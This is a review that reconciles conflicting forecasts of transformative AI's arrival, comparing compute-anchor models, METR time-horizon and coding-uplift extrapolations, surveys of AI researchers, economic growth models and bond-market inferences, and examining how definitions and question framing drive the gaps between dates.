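# Reconciling disagreeing methods for forecasting transformative AI arrival

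## What is being forecast, and how far apart are the dates?

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes the economy or society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ widely. Some forecasters expect the decisive step in 2027, while some long-run models imply a better than even chance that TAI will not have arrived by 2100. The disagreement matters because a plan that suits arrival in 2050 may be of little use if TAI is a year away.

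*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "transformative AI" to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that causes a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later modellers often defined it in measurable terms, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive work.

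### The events

TAI is defined by its effects, which depend on much besides the technology. Most forecasters therefore estimate when machines might acquire a particular ability, and leave open how quickly the large effects would follow. A forecast's target is the event it dates.

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly used two targets. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Both wordings come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The questionnaire excluded work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and asked respondents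 to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts three narrower targets. Automated Coder (AC) is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the point at which the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group cares about AC and SAR because AI that can do AI research would speed up later AI progress.

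Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most familiar label, has no settled meaning, so forecasters have to define it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses four conditions. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, these include general robotic abilities but leave out long-running independent work and new scientific insight.

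The definition of HLMI varies too. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a 2025 forecasting survey in which HLMI meant AI better than humans at every *cognitive* task, and the median participant expected it in 2030. The definition in Grace and colleagues' survey also includes physical work.

### The methods

Forecasters use four main methods, along with crowd forecasts. With compute anchors, they estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, often by analogy with the human brain, and when someone could afford that much. Trend extrapolation continues a measured series, such as the speed-up that programmers get from AI, until it crosses a chosen threshold. Expert surveys ask people who study AI for their probabilities. Economic models are based on growth, for instance on how often in history the economy has shifted to a much more productive mode. Crowd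 forecasts pool predictions from anyone who wants to make one on a platform such as Metaculus, where some 1,900 people have answered the main question about AGI.

In practice, forecasters mix these methods. The AI Futures Project extrapolates trends and feeds them into a model in which AI speeds up its own development. Each author then adjusts the result by judgement.

### Medians and ranges

A careful forecast of transformative AI's arrival is a probability distribution over dates. F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by time t. It starts near zero and rises more steeply the more confident the forecaster is about the timing. The median is the date at which F reaches 0.5. The 10–90% range runs from the date at which F reaches 0.1 to the date at which it reaches 0.9, so the forecaster gives an 80% chance that the event falls inside it.

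In some forecasts, F does not reach 0.9, or even 0.5, this century. The best-known compute model is the biological anchors report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. A review of timeline forecasts by the research group Epoch AI gives its probabilities as 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its 10% point is 2031, its median is 2052, and its 90% point is after 2100. The semi-informative priors model, also in the review, is based on how long people have tried to build AI without success. It gives only 20% by 2100, so its median is also after 2100.

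Press reports and arguments tend to quote only the median, which hides most of what a forecaster believes. In Epoch AI's review, for example, Cotra's personal forecast from 2022 (as distinct from the 2020 model) had a median of 2040, and the Metaculus crowd's median that year was 2039. Yet the crowd gave a 29% chance of arrival by 2030, compared with Cotra's 15%, and a 17% chance of arrival after 2100 or never, compared with Cotra's 3%. The 10–90% range was 2026 to 2077 for Cotra and 2025 to 2193 for the crowd. Epoch AI filled gaps in the published figures by fitting smooth curves, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but a twofold difference in the chance of arrival within eight years would matter a great deal to someone planning for it.

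Readers can also confuse the most likely year (the mode) with the median. The mode is earlier in most of these distributions because the event cannot happen in the past but could happen very late, which creates a long tail to the right. Many readers took the title of Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) as the date its authors expected. In November 2025 the authors added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly stronger than AC, was 2030.

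Many published dates also depend on a condition that people leave out when they quote them. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, but only on the assumption that most of the panel will agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives rough unconditional ones of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. F then reaches one half between 2050 and 2065, some years after the 2050 that people will quote. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts are also conditional. They assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so any government slowdown would push the real dates later.

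### Where the dates stand

The group's newest figures come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November. The authors changed their forecasts mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They all now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their separate calculations give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

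The economists differ from the other forecasters because nobody asked them for an arrival date. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of the American economy from economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The closest equivalent to a date is the probability that the 69 economists gave to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive.

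| Target | Forecast | When made | Median or central date | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAI | Biological anchors, in Epoch AI's review | 2020 | 2052 | 10% by 2031; 78% by 2100 |
| TAI or AGI | Biological anchors with newer trend data, in Sarma and colleagues | 2025 | around 2030 | none given |
| TAI or AGI | Economic "phase transitions" model, in Epoch AI's review | 2022 or earlier | after 2100 | 10% by 2042; 21% by 2100 |
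| HLMI | AI researchers, in Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| FAOL | AI researchers, in Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| AGI (non-physical work) | Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | 2050 | 25% by 2039; 75% by 2065; all conditional on AGI before 2100 |
| AGI (with robotics) | Crowd, Metaculus | mid-2026 | November 2030 | 25% by March 2028; 75% by October 2036 |
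| AC | Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | before 2030 | 60% by January 2030; 80% by January 2035 |
| SAR | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 2027 | assumes no deliberate slowdown |
| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | none given | 35–65% before 2028 |
| "Rapid" AI progress | Economists, Forecasting Research Institute | October 2025–February 2026 | none given | 14% by 2030 |

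The medians range from 2027 to beyond 2100, but they exaggerate some of the disagreement. The researchers whose median for HLMI is 2047 also gave it a 10% chance by 2027, while Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028. These near-term probabilities differ by a factor of between three and seven, which is a large gap but easier to think about than twenty years. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since TED-AI covers only cognitive work and HLMI also covers physical work.

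The Metaculus crowd and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered within months of each other, but the middle half of the crowd's distribution ends in October 2036, before the middle half of the panel's begins in 2039. The crowd's range is earlier even though its definition requires robotics and the panel's does not. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, also answered the panel's question and forecast 2047, much closer to the experts than to the crowd.

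The strangest gap in the table is within a single survey. Grace and colleagues asked the same pool of researchers about HLMI and FAOL in the same month, and the medians are 69 years apart, even though machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people would seem able to do every job. They write that they do not know what explains the gap, but it cannot be a difference in method.

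Much of the apparent conflict between methods may arise because some forecasts use older information than others. The researchers answered three years before the AI Futures Project's latest update, and medians in this field move quickly. The HLMI median fell from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The Metaculus forecast was about fifty years away in 2020. It moved two years later in the year to February 2026, when it stood at 2033, but was down to 2030 by the middle of 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave SAR only even odds of arriving before 2029. The largest shift in the table is in the biological anchors model, whose central date moves from the early 2050s to around 2030 with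 newer data on computing and algorithms.

That explanation does not apply to the economists, who are not sceptical about the technology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, they gave a combined 61% to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, against 62% among the AI experts. But they doubt that the effect on growth will be so large. They forecast American growth of about 2.5% a year. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects 3.5%, a rate the country last sustained over a decade in 1992–2001. Their 80% interval for growth in 2050 under that scenario runs from 1.0% to 7.0%, and even 7.0% is far below a tenfold acceleration. An economist could accept the AI Futures Project's dates for AI capabilities and still expect no TAI, in Karnofsky's sense, for decades.

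A forecaster who wants one answer can choose the soundest method and ignore the rest, or average across methods. Epoch AI averaged the forecasts in its review, and its weighted average had a median of 2089 for the explicit models and 2045 for the judgement-based forecasts. It warned that the result was sensitive to the weights and even more so to the averaging formula. Widening the range to cover all the methods is safer, but a range from 2027 to the next century rules out almost nothing. A forecaster can also keep the forecasts separate, on the ground that they describe different events or that at least one of them must be wrong. Which option is reasonable depends on why the forecasts conflict.

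## How does each method get from evidence to a date?

Forecasters using compute anchors or trend extrapolation estimate how far AI still has to go on some scale and divide by its rate of progress. Surveys and economic models work differently, but in every method the date depends mostly on one or two assumptions, and critics don't always focus on those.

### Compute anchors

Cotra's biological anchors model compares the computation required to train TAI with the supply of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If supply grows by the same factor every year, the wait until it meets the requirement is:

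years = log10(required ÷ available) ÷ log10(yearly growth factor)

In 2020 the most advanced system was OpenAI's language model GPT-3. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on Cotra's Bio Anchors model, puts GPT-3's training at about 10^23 arithmetic operations. It gives Cotra's expected growth rate as 3.6x a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude. If TAI needs 10^35 operations, 12 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3, it would take 12 / 0.556 = 21.6 years to arrive, which is around 2042.

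Cotra's own median was 2052, partly because growth slows down in the full model, which multiplies three trends: company spending on a training run, the falling price of computation, and improving algorithms. Spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, so Cotra assumed it would rise quickly and then level off at around 1% of the largest country's GDP.

At 3.6x a year, each extra order of magnitude in the requirement adds only 1.8 years. The growth rate matters more because it applies to all 12 orders of magnitude. At the 10.7x a year observed in AI, they take under 12 years.

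Nobody can observe in advance how much computation training transformative AI will require, so Cotra used several anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain performs over a lifetime. The evolution anchor is the computation that all animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution leading to that brain. The other anchors are Cotra's estimates of the computation needed to train a model with as many parameters as the human brain or genome has. For a brain-sized model, the estimate depends on the effective horizon, which is roughly how long the model has to think or act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Lengthening the horizon from a second to a year multiplies the requirement by about 30 million, which adds 13 years to the forecast if the computation available for training grows 3.6x a year.

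According to Epoch AI, the anchors' requirements range from 10^24 operations, at the low end of the lifetime anchor, to 10^52, at the high end of the evolution anchor. The simple formula gives 2022 and 2072 for those two values, so an uncertainty of 28 orders of magnitude in the requirement leads to a 50-year uncertainty in the date.

Cotra combined the anchors as a weighted mixture. Each anchor has its own distribution over the requirement, and the probability of TAI by year t is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the requirement lies below the compute available in that year:

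F(t) = Σ w_i × P_i(requirement ≤ compute available at t)

Cotra gave the brain-sized anchors a combined 65% of the weight, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of the anchors is enough, which is one reason the model's probability of transformative AI reaches only 78% by 2100. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out.

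The mixture covers uncertainty about how much compute is needed but not about supply. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model was overconfident because Cotra had used single values for the price of compute and the efficiency of algorithms.

More fundamentally, Cotra assumes that no further breakthrough is needed once somebody can afford a training run with enough effective compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that a new paradigm would make the whole calculation irrelevant. He also thought this pointed to earlier dates, since researchers facing a wait until the 2050s would probably find something better in the meantime. Progress so far has been smooth and has come largely from scale, which favours Cotra's assumption, but forecast dates have moved earlier, as Yudkowsky expected.

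### AI that speeds up AI research

Tom Davidson's 2023 model extends Cotra's by making growth in effective compute depend on how good AI has become. As effective compute rises, AI takes over a growing share of the tasks in hardware and software research and in the wider economy. The extra effort speeds up growth in effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. Astral Codex Ten reports that this change moved the median forecast ten years earlier, to 2043.

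The loop saves time only near the end, once AI is good enough to help. If AI doubles the pace for the last four of the 12 orders of magnitude in the earlier example, the first eight still take 14.4 years, but the last four take 3.6 years instead of 7.2, so the total falls from 21.6 years to 18. Davidson's larger shift requires AI to start helping sooner or to speed up progress more.

The strength of the loop depends mainly on whether extra research labour can speed up progress when the number of chips is fixed. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that test their ideas. If compute is the bottleneck, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks recent evidence rules out the strictest version of this view, which some economists hold, because extra labour has already sped Anthropic up by about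 2x without hitting such a limit. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. Many algorithmic advances may also work only at larger scales of training, in which case research labour alone could not produce them.

That evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3x to 3x, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7x from AI alone. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

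Lifland and colleagues nevertheless used the estimate to date SAR. They kept only the simulations from their own model in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. The median arrival date for SAR in those simulations was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 gave later dates, because it implies that the acceleration has been building more slowly.

### Trend extrapolation

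Extrapolators skip the question of what intelligence requires in principle. If the quantity they measure has been growing exponentially, they calculate:

waiting time = doubling time × log2(required level ÷ present level)

The most widely used quantity is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and times them. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each. METR fits a logistic curve that relates an agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time. The agent will also fail completely on some two-hour tasks and always succeed on others.

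METR updated the series on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The table uses those figures, counting a week as 40 hours and a year as 2,000. The last column instead uses the seven-month doubling time that METR estimated from its original data.

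| Required time horizon | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| 1 working year | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| 3 working years | 7.2 | January 2029 | February 2031 |
| 10 working years | 9.0 | July 2029 | February 2032 |

Tripling the requirement adds only about six months at the current pace, and raising it from a month to ten years adds two years. A change in the requirement still helped move Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AC to mid-2028 last spring. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that he cut the required horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, the cut alone makes the date about six months earlier. His requirement was for the horizon at 80% reliability, which is shorter than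 the 50% horizon that people usually quote. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, the dates in the middle column move about eight months later.

The formula also breaks down if no finite horizon is enough for AC, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, consider possible. With a constant doubling time, AI would never reach an infinite horizon. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, AI would reach it in 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months. For a horizon of one working year, the two assumptions differ by only about four months. The longer the required horizon, the more the date depends on the shape of the curve, which forecasters strongly disagree about. METR prefers a constant doubling time because it fits the data far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because there has been no sign of the slowdown that a logistic curve would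 need.

Horizon measurements can be imprecise. In March 2026, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or 13 months at the current pace. METR had few very long tasks at the time, and had often estimated how long they would take a person instead of timing anyone. The November update added longer tasks.

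The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks more robust than their absolute level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of growth. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the doubling time.

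However, equal steps in time horizon may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In the new fit, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range in about 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in their time horizons then may have come easily. Above 30 minutes the relationship is close to a straight line, so this problem affects growth since 2025 less.

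The larger dispute is about which tasks count. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At the other extreme, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI in their own work. For September 2026, Naam reconstructs an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmarks. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work, which would be about 12 minutes.

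A 133-fold gap is seven doublings, or 25 months at the current pace. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies, and a slower rate would delay the dates further. Naam considers the replies that some of the real tasks were impossible for anyone and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead. A forecaster could also answer that the one-year requirement already allows for the messiness of real work, since few people think AI needs to do year-long tasks to replace a programmer. If so, using the real-work figure with the same requirement counts the difficulty twice. But a fixed allowance can't correct the forecast if the two horizons are growing at different rates.

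METR's newer tests suggest where the difference comes from. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on work that a computer can check, but this is much harder when success is vague or slow to appear, as it is in choosing a research direction. Extrapolating time horizons to TAI, or even to SAR, assumes that progress on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest.

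### Extrapolating the speed-up from AI

The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolates the excess over one. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x today, a five-month doubling time for the excess, and 20x for AC. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028.

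The chief attraction of uplift is that the definition of AC says roughly what the required level should be. At that point the AI must be doing nearly all the work, and whether that means 20x or the full model's 32x changes the date by less than four months. The present level is harder to pin down:

- METR's study of developers found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks this too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.
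- Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, privately estimated 1.7x for all the labour in AI research, which suggests a higher figure for coding.
- Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4x in an internal survey in April.

The same calculation gives September 2027 if it starts from 4x. It gives spring 2030 if it starts from 1.04x, because the excess over 1x is 0.04 and has to double almost nine times.

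The doubling time also depends on self-reports. Estimates in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which would mean that the excess over 1x doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues got 3.5 months after adjusting for an unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, coming at the end of the period. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but if they overstate the excess by the same proportion each time, the doubling time is still right. Kokotajlo's five months is a compromise with colleagues who think growth has been slower.

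Constant doubling is an approximation. The AI Futures Project explains that in its full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, and uplift grows faster as AI learns to do the last tasks. The group also extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue is easy to measure but is only loosely related to the target, since it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers. The group combines the three extrapolations in a weighted mixture.

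### Expert surveys

A survey gets a date by combining researchers' own estimates. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three points on a probability curve. They gave some researchers the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take to reach each. They gave others three numbers of years, all within half a century, and asked for the probability of arrival by each. They then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This curve is flexible and has a long right tail, but it has only two adjustable parameters, so it rarely passes through all three points exactly. Finally, they averaged everyone's curves at each date. The published median is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

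To see what averaging does, suppose three respondents expect HLMI with medians of 5, 20 and 100 years, and each curve has a constant yearly chance of arrival, which is a special case of the gamma. The average curve crosses 50% after about 18 years, close to the middle respondent's median. It crosses 10% after only two years, mainly because of the respondent with the shortest median, and 90% after about 175 years, almost entirely because of the one with the longest. A minority who thought HLMI likely within four years could therefore produce an early 10% date, such as 2027, even if a typical researcher did not think it might come that soon.

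The shape of the curve matters most for late dates. A gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so a respondent who doubts the event will ever happen still gets a date, though perhaps a very distant one. Grace and colleagues' median for FAOL is 2116, 93 years after the survey and decades beyond any date in the fixed-years questions. For respondents who were asked those questions, the far end of the curve comes from the fitted formula.

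The date also depends on how the question is framed. People asked for the probability of the event by a given year tend to produce later dates than people asked for the year in which it reaches a given probability. Sarma and colleagues put this effect at 10 to 15 years for the same definition. Grace and colleagues combined the two framings, which spreads the effect across the result without removing it. The date then assumes that researchers' intuitions, collected in this way, carry information about the event, but knowing how to train a neural network doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting when machines will do every job.

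### Economic models

The longest timelines come from forecasters who ignore the details of AI and ask how often comparable things have happened. The semi-informative priors model, also by Davidson, treats each year of AI research as a trial that has so far failed. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives a 1/(n + 2) probability of success on the next trial after n failures. Counting from 1956, when the field began, to 2020 gives 64 failures and a 20% chance of success by 2036. But the rule also implies even odds of success in the first year, which is absurd for AI. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance of success by 2036 drops to 4%. Epoch AI notes that the result also depends on the start date and on whether a trial is a calendar year or a year of one researcher's work. The calculation doesn't change when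 an AI passes a difficult test, so its probabilities can stay low while the other methods' forecasts change.

The phase transitions model applies similar reasoning to the economy. It builds on the economist Robin Hanson's work on shifts to much faster growth, such as those to farming and then to industry, and counts how many times the economy doubled between them. At 3% growth the world economy doubles about every 23 years, which leaves room for only three more doublings this century, so the model makes TAI this century unlikely. The forecaster must also judge whether AI would cause the next shift.

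Other economists start from the technology. In *GATE* (2025), short for the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues combine a model of compute with a model of the whole economy. Investment in chips and research raises effective compute. The effective compute in the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do, and the remaining compute runs copies of the AI to do them. Output rises, and a forward-looking planner divides it between consumption and investment in chips and other capital. As in Cotra's model, the date of full automation depends heavily on the compute requirement that the user enters. GATE adds investment that responds to the expected payoff, so expecting automation soon helps to bring it about sooner.

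GATE also treats tasks as complements, so more of one is a poor substitute for another. In the extreme case, the scarcest task limits output. If AI does half of all tasks at no cost, workers move to the other half and output can at most double. The limit is tenfold at 90% automation and a hundredfold at 99%. Doubling output over ten years adds only about 7 percentage points to yearly growth. Tasks that are hard to automate could therefore keep growth fairly ordinary after AI can do the rest, so the date of TAI depends on how long the last tasks take to automate.

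In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, first set out in 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish try to infer a forecast from financial markets. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation) to attract savings. People who expect AI to kill them also have less reason to save, because they won't live to spend the money. Real rates should therefore be high if people expect TAI soon. In the standard model the rate is roughly r = ρ + γg, where g is expected growth in consumption, ρ is impatience, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. They also found that real rates have tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth. Since long-term rates were low, they concluded that markets did not expect TAI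 within the next few decades.

Low interest rates are strong evidence against a market consensus that TAI is imminent, but weak evidence against a modest chance of it. Suppose that a bond pays out in T years, and that with probability p TAI arrives first and makes the payment worthless because the owner has died or no longer needs the money. Investors will pay only (1 − p) times the usual price, which raises the yearly yield by −ln(1 − p)/T. On a thirty-year bond, a 10% chance of TAI adds only 0.35 percentage points, which would be hard to detect, and a 50% chance adds 2.3 points. The Metaculus crowd gives about 75% to AGI within ten years. If bondholders agreed, and expected TAI to follow at once, the yield on a ten-year bond would be 14 points higher than otherwise. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds was about 2% at the end of 2025.

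One weakness of the argument is that bond prices may not reflect a considered view on AI. A trader who expects TAI in 2032 could bet on higher rates now, but might lose money for years before anyone else agreed, and few funds can wait that long. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish can reply that anyone confident of TAI could simply borrow cheaply today and spend the money. That works for people with good credit, though few of them seem to do it. Another weakness is that the link between growth and rates is looser than the formula implies. If AI makes the future more uncertain or threatens people's wages, they may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. Government deficits and central banks also affect rates.

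The real yield on thirty-year US government bonds rose from about 1.5% in early 2023 to about 2.5% at the end of 2025. If TAI explained the whole rise, the formula would give a 26% chance of TAI within thirty years, but heavy government borrowing is an obvious alternative explanation. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the connection more directly by examining US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, that means investors became less optimistic about growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely, the opposite of what a TAI forecaster would predict. This evidence is limited because there were only a few releases and other news moved yields in the same weeks.

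Investment in AI is a more bullish signal. Sarma and colleagues treat capital spending as a useful input to a forecast because the people spending the money lose it if they are wrong. But a company can earn back a very large investment by selling software to other businesses, without changing the economy's growth rate. Investors who buy AI shares and investors who hold thirty-year bonds at 2.5% could both be right if AI is extremely profitable but falls well short of a second Industrial Revolution.

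## How much of the gap comes from forecasting different events?

Sarma and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, think that much of the apparent disagreement arises because forecasters are predicting the dates of different events. In their example, an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

### Three stages

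The arrival of transformative AI can be divided into three stages. A capability exists as soon as one AI system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment follows when people use the capability in common products and workflows. Societal change occurs when AI measurably affects something like productivity, employment or national security.

| Stage | Forecasts that date it |
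|---|---|
| Some AI has the capability | Compute anchors; AC, SAR and TED-AI; HLMI and FAOL in surveys of researchers; AGI on Metaculus |
| People use it widely | Economists' forecasts of how much work will involve AI |
| Society changes | Economists' growth forecasts; the phase transitions model; inferences from interest rates |

Some targets are hard to classify as either a capability or its consequences. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecast when AGI would be on sale, which would be somewhat after the capability first exists. Cotra's model nominally dates TAI, but it calculates when somebody could afford to train the AI. Comparing the model's median of 2052 with the phase transitions model's date, after 2100, therefore means comparing a capability with its consequences.

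The stages can be far apart. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to follow. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take as long, because companies can distribute software over the internet almost at once and very capable AI might help deploy itself. They point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But that figure counts people who tried a product, while the electricity figure measures productivity, so it is weak evidence of how long the last stage will take.

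### One survey, two dates

The difference between capability and deployment can't explain why the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues has a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL). Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore adoption when answering both questions, so both forecasts are about capability.

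FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, but its forecast date was more than sixty years later in all three surveys in the series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, the 50% date was 122 years away for FAOL and 45 years away for HLMI. In the 2022 survey, the 50% dates were 2164 for FAOL and 2060 for HLMI.

The gap probably doesn't arise because different people answered the two questions (1,714 researchers for HLMI and 774 for FAOL in 2023). The survey team chose who got which question at random, which should balance differences between the groups, and chance is unlikely to produce a gap this large three times in a row. Random assignment matters because forecasts can vary a great deal with who answers. In 2016, Asian researchers expected HLMI in 30 years and North Americans in 74.

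The wording is a better candidate. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL forecasts may reflect fears of war or collapse. This could account for part of the gap, but probably not most of it. A straight line between FAOL's published points, 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, gives about 15% by 2047, when HLMI reaches 50%. For the assumption alone to explain the difference, researchers would have to think major disruption about 70% likely by then and expect no full automation if it happened.

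Before giving a date for full automation, the FAOL group also gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such hard cases could easily have led them to give later dates. Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may picture physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task". The answers about which occupations would be automated last are evidence against this. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, and the skilled trades were not in the top five.

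Some respondents may also have imagined adoption despite the instruction. RAND's researchers read FAOL as adoption even though they had the published paper, so a busy respondent could well have done the same.

Whatever the cause, the probabilities are incoherent as the views of a single group, because two random samples of the same population should not give such different answers about nearly the same event. Individual researchers may still have been consistent, since nobody answered both questions. Most probably have no settled distribution in mind and construct one when asked. The HLMI answers support this, since the 50% date was 17 years away when the question fixed the probabilities and 34 years away when it fixed the years.

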